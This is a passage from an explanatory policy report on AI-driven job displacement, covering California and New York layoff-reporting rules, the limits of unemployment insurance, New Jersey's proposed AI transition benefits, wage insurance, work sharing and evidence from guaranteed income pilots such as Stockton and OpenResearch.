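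The order covers more than layoff notices. The labor agency must review severance pay and other support for displaced workers, including compensation in company shares, and suggest better ways to connect unemployed people with training. By October 15, 2026, it had to review how unions and employers were dealing with AI in collective bargaining and whether existing training programs suited growing industries. The Employment Development Department had the same deadline for an "AI playbook" to help local workforce boards serve people in exposed occupations. The department also had 90 days to launch a dashboard that uses unemployment insurance data to show AI's effects on employment across sectors.

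The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the order gave workers no new power to deal with AI but commissioned several studies. But the dashboard could be a more useful source of information about job losses than the new notices, because unemployment insurance data include layoffs far too small for Cal-WARN to cover. Its usefulness depends on which data the department uses and how finely it breaks them down.

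### Annual reports in New York

New York's bill would require businesses to report AI's effects on their workforce regardless of the size of a layoff. Both houses approved S8706-B, which supporters call the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). By March 1 each year, businesses would report on the previous calendar year, estimating how many employees they had displaced or put on shorter hours because of AI, and how many they had hired or given longer hours because of it. They would also estimate how many previously filled positions they had decided to leave empty.

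The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require reports from any business entity that does business in the state and either employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. Summaries describe its coverage differently. The Post-Journal mentions businesses with more than 50 employees, while a State Senate press release refers to private employers. Under the bill's text, a listed company with 20 employees would have to report. The bill doesn't say that the 50 people must work in New York. Read literally, it would apply to a Texas company with 60 employees and one salesperson in Albany, but it leaves unclear whether that company should include its Texas jobs in its report.

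If the Sacramento software company did business in New York, it would report 40 displaced employees and 30 unfilled positions, instead of nothing. It would also report any jobs it had added because of AI. This improves on a layoff notice, since AI has led some firms in the New York Fed's survey to hire more people. But the bill would not cover jobs that were never created. If a young company grew from 100 to 120 people with AI, but would have grown to 160 without it, it would not report the 40 missing jobs, because no one had ever held them.

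The Department of Labor would have 120 days after the deadline to publish totals by industry, location and business size. The bill doesn't specify whether the individual reports would stay confidential. Companies that fear publicity might answer more frankly if they were clearly promised confidentiality.

A business that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It would first have 90 days after being notified to correct the violation, and if it did, the commissioner would have to reduce or waive the penalty. A company that didn't report for a full year would owe at most $182,500, a trivial sum for a large bank. The bill sets no separate penalty for a poor estimate, so a company that reported zero every year would probably be safe unless officials had other evidence.

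Governor Hochul had not acted on the reporting bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) described its sponsors' efforts to hurry her. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that on November 23 she signed 40 other bills and vetoed 21, including one to make generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers. It is unclear whether she has since decided on the reporting bill. Its contents might also change after her signature, since she agreed to sign at least five of the November bills in exchange for changes that the legislature will pass next year.

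If the governor signs S8706-B as written, it will take effect immediately. The first reports could be due on March 1, 2027, and the department's first public summary by June 29. This would leave little time for the department to design the forms, or for companies to reconstruct decisions they made in early 2026 without expecting to report them.

### Can employers know what AI caused?

California's law and New York's bill both depend on employers to judge why jobs disappeared. SB 951's June wording covered only layoffs caused entirely by AI, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that the cause was "nearly impossible to establish". The Assembly committee agreed that almost no layoff would meet that test and widened it to include layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI.

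To support its argument, the group said that employers in New York had attributed no layoffs solely to AI. But none had named technology even as a contributing cause, so New York's results offer little evidence about the difference between a sole cause and a partial one.

The wording of a law can change the count enormously. The insurer in the earlier example lays off 60 claims processors when its sales fall, but would have laid off only 30 without its new software. Under the June version of SB 951, it would report no AI layoffs, because AI was not the whole cause. Under the signed law, it could reasonably report the 30 additional layoffs. Under New York's bill, which counts employees displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, it could report all 60. Even if every company reported honestly, it would make little sense to add California's totals to New York's, or to compare two companies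 that read the same phrase differently.

Even the figure of 30 is an estimate, because the insurer would have to work out how many people it would have kept if sales had fallen as much but it hadn't had the software. A manager who planned the software purchase and the layoffs together might have a good idea, but one who cut a budget and let each department decide how to cope probably wouldn't.

Some cases are much easier. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, linked a cut of about 40% of its workforce to AI tools and said the business was strong and its profitability was improving. His statement does not prove that AI could do the work, but Block would find it awkward to leave AI out of a California notice about the same jobs. The Assembly committee also cites a report that Oracle laid off 30,000 people worldwide to pay for AI infrastructure. Such a layoff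 would not count under SB 951 unless AI also replaced or automated the jobs, even though Oracle might have kept them if it had not been spending on AI.

Surveys also weaken the claim that employers cannot say how AI affects their hiring and layoffs. Respondents to the New York Fed's survey distinguish between layoffs, reduced hiring and extra hiring because of AI. Their answers vary too much from year to year to be precise, but answers from many businesses can still show whether reduced hiring is more common than layoffs, even if no single company's number is very reliable.

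Employers have more incentive to deny AI's role in an official report than in an anonymous survey. A California employer that accepts AI as a substantial cause must describe the jobs, the tasks and the technology under a conspicuous heading, while an employer that denies it has nothing to add. Workers and local governments can sue under Cal-WARN, and an employer that fails to give notice can owe up to 60 days of back pay. But SB 951 does not specify whether a notice without the AI details counts as a failure to give notice. Workers who sued over the omission would also need evidence that AI was a substantial cause, and the employer holds most of that evidence.

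The same details may also discourage companies from falsely attributing layoffs to AI. A chief executive can tell investors that AI made a layoff possible without naming any task it performs. On a California notice, the company would have to name the tasks, and the workers who used to do them would read it. The state's count could therefore be more reliable than Challenger's for the layoffs it includes, but still miss many others caused by AI. If the first quarterly summaries show few AI layoffs, this will be weak evidence that few are happening.

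### Learning from records instead

Payroll records don't require anyone to name a cause. Employers regularly report each worker's pay to the state for unemployment insurance. For the software company in Sacramento, these records would show 40 people leaving the payroll and far fewer joining it than in earlier years. The records would also include small employers, and the extra cost to businesses would be low because they already file them.

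The records do not explain changes in employment. Most states do not collect workers' occupations with their wages, so officials would see that the company had shrunk but not that it had hired fewer junior programmers. California's dashboard is supposed to show effects by sector, which would group a bank's programmers with its security guards. Adding each worker's occupation to the records would help a great deal, but researchers would still have to separate AI's effects from those of interest rates and other influences.

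AI companies have different evidence, because they can see which tasks people give to their systems, and where. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that tracks AI use across the workforce. In the figures cited by the Assembly committee, California ranked fifth, behind Washington DC, Massachusetts, Washington state and New York. Such data could show a rapid rise in AI use for bookkeeping, for example, before any bookkeeper received a layoff notice. But they would not show whether the customers employed fewer bookkeepers, since the bookkeepers themselves might be using the AI. One developer's figures also omit its competitors' customers, and the developer decides what to publish.

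Usage data and payroll records are more informative together, as in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study. A state could similarly have businesses report when they introduced AI and for which tasks, which they generally know, and researchers could use payroll records to estimate how employment changed afterward. Comparing early adopters with other companies would be imperfect, because early adopters may already be growing or shrinking faster. But the estimates would not depend on a manager's opinion about the cause of each job loss.

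New York's bill would provide some of the information such a study needs. Every covered business would have to submit the job estimates and also describe what it uses AI for, how often and for how long, even if it had laid nobody off. The Department of Labor also runs the state's unemployment insurance, so it could compare those descriptions with changes in each company's payroll. The bill does not require that comparison, but it lets the department add reporting requirements. The department could start by asking for the month each business began using AI for a particular kind of work.

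## How well does unemployment insurance cover workers displaced by AI?

Workers whose jobs are cut can usually claim unemployment insurance, whatever the reason for the cut. States can therefore pay people displaced by AI without having to decide whether AI caused the job loss, a question that has complicated the reporting laws. The amount depends on where the person worked and how much they earned. A customer-service agent can get about half of their former pay in California or New York, while a well-paid programmer gets a much smaller share. A graduate who never found a first job does not qualify.

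### From past wages to a weekly benefit

The state agency first checks the wages that employers reported for the worker during a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), California requires at least $1,300 in the highest-paid quarter, or $900 if wages for the whole period are at least 1.25 times that quarter's. New York requires $3,500 in the highest-paid quarter and total wages of at least 1.5 times that quarter's. Florida uses the same multiple as New York and requires total wages of at least $3,400. The claimant must also be able to work and looking for a job, and generally can't have quit without good reason.

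Next, the agency calculates the weekly benefit. New York and Florida generally take one twenty-sixth of the worker's wages in their best quarter. Since a quarter has 13 weeks, this comes to half of their weekly pay in that quarter. California's formula gives the same result for most workers and slightly more for the lowest paid. But each state also sets a maximum, and many office workers earn enough to reach it.

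For a programmer who earned $120,000 a year, or about $2,308 a week, and worked steadily through the base period, the formula would give about $1,154 a week in all three states, but none of them pays that much.

| | California | New York | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly maximum, January 2026 | $450 | $869 | $275 |
| Replacement rate | 19.5% | 37.7% | 11.9% |
| Weeks available | 26 | 26 | 12 |
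| Total possible benefit | $11,700 | $22,594 | $3,300 |

New York gives every eligible claimant 26 weeks. California and Florida also cap total benefits at a fraction of base-period wages, but the programmer earned too much for that cap to reduce their benefits. Florida ties its maximum number of weeks to the state's unemployment rate, and CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists it as 12. The programmer's total benefits there would be less than a week and a half of their old salary. In February 2026, the Florida House's *House Amendment Bill No. HB 191* proposed a maximum weekly benefit of $375, which would still replace only 16% of the programmer's pay.

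Workers reach the maximum benefit at a salary of about $28,600 in Florida, $46,800 in California and $90,400 in New York. A customer-service agent who earned $42,000 would receive half of their pay in California and New York, and about a third in Florida. Unemployment insurance protects this worker much better than it protects the programmer, though both do work that AI can do.

States can change these amounts quickly when they have the money. New York's maximum was $504 until October 2025, when the state raised it after repaying a federal loan. City & State's *Weekly unemployment insurance benefits set to increase* (2025) reported that the state expected 27% of recipients to get the new maximum and another 28% to get a smaller increase. The maximum may have risen again since January. Under the law in the New York State Senate's *Rights to benefits*, the maximum becomes half of the state's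 average weekly wage from October 2026 if the benefit fund is healthy enough, and it can't fall from one year to the next.

A federal-state program called Extended Benefits adds up to 13 weeks of benefits, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment is high. CBPP reports that no state currently qualifies. If AI eliminates jobs in a few occupations while the rest of the economy keeps hiring, the state's unemployment rate may never rise enough to activate the program, even if the displaced workers search for a long time.

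### People with no claim

A graduate who has never held a job has no base-period wages and so cannot claim unemployment insurance. This is a serious gap if AI is reducing employment mainly by leading employers to hire fewer young people.

A graduate who loses a first job soon after starting it may not qualify for unemployment insurance. For example, a graduate with no earlier wages might earn $18,000 in a single calendar quarter before the employer cuts the position. The claim would fail in New York and Florida because all the wages fall in one quarter. It could succeed in California, and the graduate would then get $450 a week for 20 weeks, because total benefits there can't exceed half of base-period wages.

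Most independent contractors don't qualify either, because the companies that hire them don't pay unemployment tax on their fees. The Office of Rep. Frankel's *Florida Unemployment Benefits Background One Pager* lists the self-employed, contractors and people without enough work history among those who needed a separate federal program during the pandemic. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI can lose all their income and still be ineligible for benefits, unless the state decides the translator was legally an employee.

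Regular unemployment insurance doesn't compensate workers who take a permanent full-time job at much lower pay. A programmer who earned $120,000 and finds an $80,000 job after a month stops receiving benefits and bears the whole $40,000 loss.

### New Jersey's proposal

New Jersey lawmakers have proposed extra benefits specifically for people displaced by AI. They introduced the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) in the Assembly as A5316 on June 23, and the Assembly referred it to a committee the same day. The bill has a Senate counterpart, S4458. FastDemocracy's *A 5316* (2026) showed no votes by early August. The current legislature has until January 2028 to pass the bill.

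Under the bill, certified workers could receive 26 weeks of benefits beyond the ordinary maximum, but only for weeks when they were enrolled in an approved credential course, apprenticeship or employer's retraining program. At New Jersey's January 2026 maximum weekly benefit of $905, the extension would be worth up to $23,530. New Jersey already extends benefits for some displaced workers in approved training, regardless of why they lost their jobs, so part of the extension may not be new.

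The bill would also require employers with at least 100 workers in the state to give 90 days' notice if they expected an AI system to eliminate, reduce or materially restructure 25 or more positions within a year. The notice would be due 90 days before the employer started using the system, although MultiState describes it as notice before layoffs. Workers might therefore learn of the plan well before any layoff, and the state would hear about some reorganizations that never led to one. An employer that gave no notice would owe $3,000 per affected worker. Officials could look for unreported cases by comparing the notices with unemployment claims.

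The money would come from a new AI Displacement Account, which would receive 15% of the revenue dedicated to the state's Workforce Development Partnership Fund. According to a statement attached to the bill, that fund totals about $188 million. If that were its annual revenue, the account would get about $28 million a year, enough to pay about 1,200 people the maximum benefit for 26 weeks, with nothing left for the bill's other programs.

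Most of the 15% would come from the general training account for displaced workers, which the bill would cut from 25% of the fund's revenue to 12%. The rest would come from the labor commissioner's discretionary account, which would fall from 5% to 3%. Someone who lost a job because a factory moved would have a much smaller training budget to draw on, while someone displaced by AI could use the new account. If that account ran short, the state would pay extended benefits first, wage insurance second and training grants last. That order is odd because the program pays extended benefits only to people in training.

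### How would the state know that AI was the cause?

Workers would apply to a division of New Jersey's labor department, which would have 30 days to decide. They would qualify if their positions would have survived without the employer's AI system, or if the system was "a substantial contributing cause" of the change. The division would presume that AI was responsible if the employer had named the worker's job classification in a notice, or if it had adopted within the previous 24 months AI that performed "substantially identical" functions. Evidence could overturn this presumption.

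These presumptions would help a call-center agent whose employer installed a voice system to answer the same calls. They would do less for a programmer laid off after the employer found that four people with AI could do the work of five. No system does the programmer's whole job, and the employer may not have filed a notice about one position. The programmer would then have to show how AI led to the layoff, using records that the employer holds.

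The earlier example of the insurer is harder still, because none of its 60 laid-off claims processors can show that they are among the 30 who would have kept their jobs without the software. A strict test that requires each worker to show this could exclude all 60, while the "substantial contributing cause" test could include them all.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports or offshoring, avoided this problem by certifying groups of workers. Workers, their union, their employer or a state official could petition the US Department of Labor. Investigators collected sales and production figures from the company and could ask its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which the law defined as "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". Once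 the department certified a group, its members didn't have to prove that imports had caused their own layoffs. Congress let the department's power to certify new groups lapse in July 2022.

New Jersey could decide eligibility for a group of workers at once, as in trade cases, but it couldn't rely on the same kind of evidence. Imports cross a border, and customers outside the company can confirm what they bought. Most of the evidence about software is inside the company, in contracts, usage records and staffing plans. Even in trade cases, the economist Benjamin Hyman found in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), some federal investigators approved petitions much more readily than others, so similar workers could get help or be refused it depending on who handled the case.

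The bill would also treat workers in the same job market differently depending on which technology replaced them, because its definition of AI excludes general-purpose software and basic rule-based automation. A bookkeeper replaced by a language model could qualify for 52 weeks of ordinary and extended benefits combined, while one replaced by conventional accounting software would not qualify for the AI extension.

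Certification would add work for agencies that already have trouble paying ordinary claims. New York planned to close its unemployment system for nine to 12 days in November 2026 while it replaced decades-old technology. *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* (Campbell and Chen, 2026) reported that some businesses still had to send information by fax. About 106,000 people had claimed benefits for one week in October, and many faced late payments. A state could avoid certification by raising its maximum benefit for everyone, but it would then also spend more on people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

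### Do longer benefits delay a return to work?

When states extend unemployment benefits, people stay out of work longer, but by much less than the length of the extension. In April 2011, Missouri abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks for new claimants. In *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas (2018) compared people who claimed just before the cut with those who claimed just after. For each week cut from the maximum, claimants spent about a quarter of a week less out of work.

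German workers responded less strongly than Missouri workers to a change in how long benefits lasted. In *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle*, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2012) studied a rule that gave some workers 18 months of benefits instead of 12 once they turned 42. They compared workers on either side of that age and found that each extra month of available benefits added a little over a tenth of a month to the time without work. If the Missouri and German results applied in New Jersey, 26 extra weeks of benefits would lengthen the average period out of work by roughly three to seven weeks.

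The comparison with New Jersey is loose because neither of these extensions depended on training. A course can keep someone from taking a job while it lasts, so the initial delay in returning to work could be longer. That delay might be worthwhile for a worker whose old occupation is shrinking, but only if the course leads to a better job. Extra time alone seems to make little difference to job quality. *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber, 2017) found that nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised wages in the next job by about half a percent. German research found a small fall in wages.

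### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Wage insurance rewards a quick return to work. New Jersey's bill would pay half of the gap between a displaced worker's old and new wages, up to $400 a week for 52 weeks. If the programmer went from a $120,000 job to an $80,000 one, the state would pay about $385 a week, or $20,000 over the year. To qualify, a worker must have earned no more than $250,000 a year and held the old job for at least 12 months.

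To qualify for wage insurance, the worker must also accept a new job within 26 weeks of losing the old one. The extended benefits start only after ordinary benefits run out, which for most steady earners happens after about 26 weeks, so someone who used them to retrain would usually be too late for wage insurance. Workers would have to choose between the two programs early, when they know least about how long their search will take.

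The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered it to workers aged 50 and over. The program generally paid half the gap between a worker's old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, to people who earned no more than $50,000 in their new jobs. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The difference later faded, but eligible workers earned more in total because they returned to work sooner. The program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

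An earlier Canadian experiment, the Earnings Supplement Project, had less encouraging results. In the 1990s, it offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings, up to C$250 a week, if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points. Because the workers were chosen at random, the result is hard to dismiss, and New Jersey shouldn't count on the larger effect found in the United States.

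Both programs served people who could find other jobs if they accepted lower pay, and many of the American participants were older factory workers. A displaced bookkeeper may be in a similar position. The result for a programmer depends on whether AI has also reduced hiring in the jobs they would move into, because a wage supplement makes a low offer more attractive but can't help someone who gets no offers.

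### Sharing the remaining work

Short-time compensation, often called work sharing, pays part of an unemployment benefit to people who keep their jobs but lose hours. An employer that needs 20% less work can put five people on four-day weeks instead of laying off one of them. With New York's maximum weekly benefit of $869, each of five programmers earning $2,308 a week would lose about $462 in pay and receive $174 in benefits, keeping about 88% of their former income. The state would pay $869 a week in total, the same as for one laid-off programmer.

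Michigan made its work-sharing program more flexible in July 2026. Employers there can now reduce hours by 10% to 60%, compared with 15% to 45% before, according to Michigan Business Network. But participation is voluntary, and in 2020 the New Jersey Legislature noted that very few employers had historically shown interest in New Jersey's program. Layoffs can be simpler, because an employer might need weeks to draw up a work-sharing plan, get union approval and have the state authorize it.

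Italy offers some of the strongest evidence on what happens when employers do use such a scheme. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) compared otherwise similar firms with and without access during and after the 2008 financial crisis, using the fact that eligibility depended on a firm's size and industry. In firms that used the scheme, hours per worker fell by about 40%, while the number of employees was about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been.

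But the jobs often didn't last. Less productive firms were more likely to use the scheme, and workers' advantage largely disappeared once the payments ended. When a slump persisted, the subsidy also kept people in weak firms and slowed hiring by stronger ones. If AI permanently removes a fifth of a team's work, work sharing will probably just postpone the layoff. Work sharing is more promising when an employer expects to need the whole team again, or can use the freed day each week to train people for other work in the company.

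## What do local guaranteed income pilots show?

A guaranteed income can reach the graduates and freelancers whom unemployment insurance leaves out, because people don't need past wages or a layoff to qualify. American governments and charities have tested the idea. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people.

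No state, province or city appears to have approved or paid a guaranteed income for people displaced by AI. Most pilots chose people for their low incomes, whether or not they had lost a job. These pilots are still the best available guide to what displaced workers might do with the money. Recipients in the largest trials worked slightly less than they otherwise would have.

### Payments to people displaced by AI

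BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income, reported in March that a small private program called the "AI Dividend" had begun paying $1,000 a month for a year to workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The organizers planned to support between 25 and 50 people and had $300,000, which is enough for 25. They hoped to distribute $3 million during 2026, enough for 250 people, by pressing AI companies to contribute. The advocacy group What We Will runs the program with the AI Commons Project, part of the nonprofit Fund for Guaranteed Income, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*.

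California lawmakers had already considered a public version in their 2023–24 session. AB 3058 would have paid $1,000 a month for 12 months to people unemployed because of automation or AI, but it did not become law. Applicants would first have had to use up their unemployment benefits, so the bill would have excluded graduates and freelancers who couldn't claim any. The state would also have had to decide whether AI or automation had caused each person's unemployment, the same difficult judgment that New Jersey's bill would require.

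Governor Newsom's May 2026 order on AI and jobs requires agencies to explore "universal basic capital", which generally means giving people a stake in investments (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). Unlike guaranteed income pilots, the announcement sets up no cash payments.

Other governments are expanding guaranteed income without linking it to AI. Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved permanent funding for a program in 2025. Its board raised the budget from $7.5 million to $12.5 million on November 19, 2026, according to the campaigners Tramil and Hobbs (2026) in *Cook County made history on guaranteed income*. At $500 a month, the amount the county paid in an earlier pilot, the new budget would support about 2,100 people for a year if administration cost nothing. The Illinois General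 Assembly's *Guaranteed Income Program Act* would pay $500 a month for two years to 3,250 low-to-moderate-income families chosen by lottery. The bill had reached a Senate committee by February 2026.

### Full-time work in Stockton

The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration, or SEED, is the best-known American pilot and the usual source for the claim that cash helps people find work. It paid 131 residents of Stockton, California, $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, report sending invitations to 4,200 households in neighborhoods at or below the city's median household income of $46,033. They then randomly assigned the people who responded to receive the money or join a control group of 200.

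Over the first year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose 12 percentage points, from 28% to 40%, compared with five points in the control group, according to New America's *Exploring SEED*. In CBS News' *Experiment in guaranteed income leads to more work and better health*, Amy Castro, who helped lead the study, said many people who could have worked full time had been unable to miss even one shift to apply for a better job. The $500 a month helped, she said, because it let them afford to lose a day's pay.

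This may be true of some recipients, but the groups started from different points. According to West and Castro's figures, 32% of the control group already worked full time before the payments began, so a rise of five points would have taken it to about 37%. The two groups finished the year only about three points apart.

The sample was too small to detect such a difference. In February 2020, a year into the payments, 87 recipients and 88 members of the control group answered the questions about psychological distress. If similar numbers answered the question about work, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points. The payments could have raised full-time employment substantially, lowered it or had no effect.

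A later summary, Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023), reported that the money moved people from unemployment into employment throughout the study. But West and Castro's published measure of employment is unusual because it counts stay-at-home parents and caregivers as employed. It therefore can't show whether people took paid jobs, though it may be a reasonable way to study whether they have a settled role in life.

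SEED provides better evidence on stress than on work. In the first year, recipients' monthly incomes varied less than the control group's, and they reported less psychological distress, more energy and better physical functioning. Most of these differences were no longer statistically significant in the second year, when the pandemic disrupted everyone's finances, and none remained six months after the payments stopped.

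### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The research organization OpenResearch studied a much larger trial. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund it, partly because he was concerned that technology would eliminate jobs. Two nonprofits, rather than a government, paid the participants, who came from 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago.

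In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household incomes averaged about $29,900 in 2019. They randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 got $50 a month, which helped keep them in the study. Recipients kept the money regardless of what they earned or whether they answered the surveys.

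The payments reduced labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the control group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Both groups' earnings rose over time, so many recipients still earned more than before, but their earnings grew more slowly than they would have without the payments. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents, so its total income rose by about 71 cents.

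Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, job searching or self-improvement. They also found no improvement in job quality, despite asking detailed questions about working conditions, and could rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents. Recipients expressed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to have started one. Some younger recipients may have pursued more education, though the trial found no significant effect on degrees. Measures of well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

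These results are unusually reliable for a cash pilot. About 96% of participants answered the final main survey. The researchers also obtained payroll records for most participants. These records seem to show a larger reduction in work than the surveys do. Pathways to Work, a federal review of employment research, rated the study "High".

In the trial, recipients' hours and incomes fell by about 5% to 6%, but there was no evidence that large numbers stopped working. Recipients could spend more on food, housing and other needs. The results undermine the argument that a guaranteed income pays for itself by helping people into better jobs.

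### Why Stockton and OpenResearch seem to disagree

| Pilot | Recipients | Payment | Control group | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton | 131 people | $500 a month for 2 years | 200, unpaid | Too imprecise to tell |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 people | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 on $50 a month | 3.9-point fall in participation |
| Compton, California | 695 households | $450 a month on average for 2 years | 1,402 households | Moderate fall in other income |
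| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 people | $400 a month for 9 months | 730 residents | No significant effect |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | 400 mothers | $333 a month for 6 years | 600 on $20 a month | No effect found on mothers' employment |

Sample size probably explains most of the difference between the Stockton and OpenResearch results. Stockton's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall like the one in OpenResearch's trial, so the two results don't conflict.

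*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* found 30 randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people employed by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. If the first average gives every trial equal weight, the payments raised employment by an average of about 1.4 points in the 26 smaller trials. The four large trials had 55% of all the recipients, so an average weighted by recipients would probably be negative.

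Small samples alone can't explain why the smaller trials lean toward a positive result, since chance errors should go in both directions. Missing responses might explain part of the lean. By the end of SEED, only about 55% of recipients and 35% of the control group were still providing data, and Local News Matters' *Study of Stockton guaranteed income pilot finds pandemic dampened positive results* (2023) reported that researchers could not reach many participants during the pandemic. If people in the control group who found full-time jobs were too busy to respond, the payments would look better for employment than they were. West and Castro checked that the people who dropped out resembled the others at the start, but their later outcomes could still have differed.

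The payments also differed in size. Stockton's $500 was about a quarter of the typical recipient's monthly income, while OpenResearch's $1,000 was about 40% of average household income. A smaller sum may let someone miss a shift for an interview but not work fewer hours permanently. Duration may matter too, since Stockton's encouraging figures come from the first 12 months, and in OpenResearch's trial the fall in earnings grew over three years.

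The pandemic affected the trials differently. Stockton's trial had one normal year, then one in which businesses closed and the federal government sent relief payments to both recipients and the control group. Most of OpenResearch's results come from 2022 and 2023, when vaccines were available and incomes were rising. Stockton's recipients might have behaved differently in a normal second year. However, the review of 30 trials found no strong pattern by date, so timing is a less convincing explanation than size.

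Cash programs have had different effects in different cities, so no single figure can describe them all. Recipients in Compton got about as much money as those in Stockton and reduced their other income. Recipients in Chelsea got $400 a month for only nine months, in the middle of the pandemic, and did not significantly change their employment or hours. Both pilots were several times larger than Stockton's, and their results make it hard to defend a general claim that cash increases employment.

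### Would a laid-off programmer respond in the same way?

OpenResearch's study excluded most of the office workers this question concerns. A participant's household income in 2019 could not exceed three times the federal poverty line, or about $37,500 for someone living alone. The customer-service agent on $42,000 in the earlier example would have earned too much if living alone, and the programmer on $120,000 would have earned far too much. Only about a fifth of participants had a bachelor's degree, and 42% had no job when the study began.

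The programmer would probably be less able to live on the money, because $12,000 a year is a tenth of their former salary and their rent or mortgage payments may reflect what they used to earn. The payment would still be useful alongside unemployment insurance. In California, $1,000 a month would add about $231 a week to the maximum benefit of $450. Together they would replace about 30% of the programmer's old wage, compared with 19.5% from unemployment insurance alone.

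Studies of lottery winners provide mixed evidence about people with higher incomes. Vivalt and colleagues report that winners reduced their work less than OpenResearch's recipients did in two studies, one of them Swedish, but more in a recent American study. Lottery winners are also an imperfect comparison for displaced workers, because winners usually have a job and become richer, while a displaced worker who receives $1,000 a month is usually still poorer than before losing their job.

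OpenResearch's data on people between jobs are more relevant. The payments lengthened the average period without work by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications. Vivalt and colleagues consider the extra time small compared with the effect of longer unemployment benefits. One reason may be that the payments continue after someone takes a job, while unemployment benefits stop. For a programmer whose salary falls from $120,000 to $80,000, a guaranteed income would work somewhat like wage insurance, replacing $12,000 of the lost $40,000 each year while the payments lasted.

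Supporters also hope that cash would let displaced workers wait for a job that uses their skills. OpenResearch found no sign of this. Similarly, nine more weeks of unemployment benefits in Austria barely raised wages in workers' next jobs. Specialists might gain more from a longer search than OpenResearch's participants did, because they lose more by taking the first job available. No pilot has tested this, and a longer search would help little if AI had reduced hiring throughout their field.

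*Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor*, by Seefeldt, Lopez and colleagues (2026), describes a more targeted pilot in the Michigan city, which paid $528 a month to 100 gig workers and small-business owners with low or moderate incomes. Another 100 similar workers formed a comparison group, and recipients spent the money mostly on necessities, according to the University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. A study of this size could detect a large change in how much people work but, like Stockton's, could not distinguish a change of four or five percentage points from chance variation.

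Most pilots also told participants when the money would end. Someone who will be paid for three years has a strong reason to keep a job, because they will need it in the fourth. A permanent program might reduce work more, but it could also give people enough security to begin a long course, which a 12-month payment does not.

The results may not apply even to other low-income workers if the payments cause them to lose existing benefits. OpenResearch's partners excluded people in subsidized housing and those receiving federal disability payments, who might have lost more than they gained. Illinois passed a law so that recipients could keep their food and childcare assistance, while Texas protected only help with energy bills and Medicaid, the public health insurance program. A city starting its own program would need to consider how the payments affect eligibility for state and federal aid.

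### When a whole town loses work

A pilot that pays a few hundred people in a large city has little effect on the city's employers, so it can't show what would happen if an insurer closed the largest office in a small town. Suppose 1,000 customer-service agents there lost jobs paying $42,000 a year. The town would lose $3.5 million a month in wages, and paying each agent $1,000 a month would replace $1 million of that. Local restaurants and shops would lose fewer customers than without the payments, but they would probably still lay people off.

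The effect of cash on work might also matter less in a town with few jobs. A recipient who searches less may leave a job unfilled if employers are having trouble hiring, but when 50 people apply for every vacancy, someone else will usually take the job.

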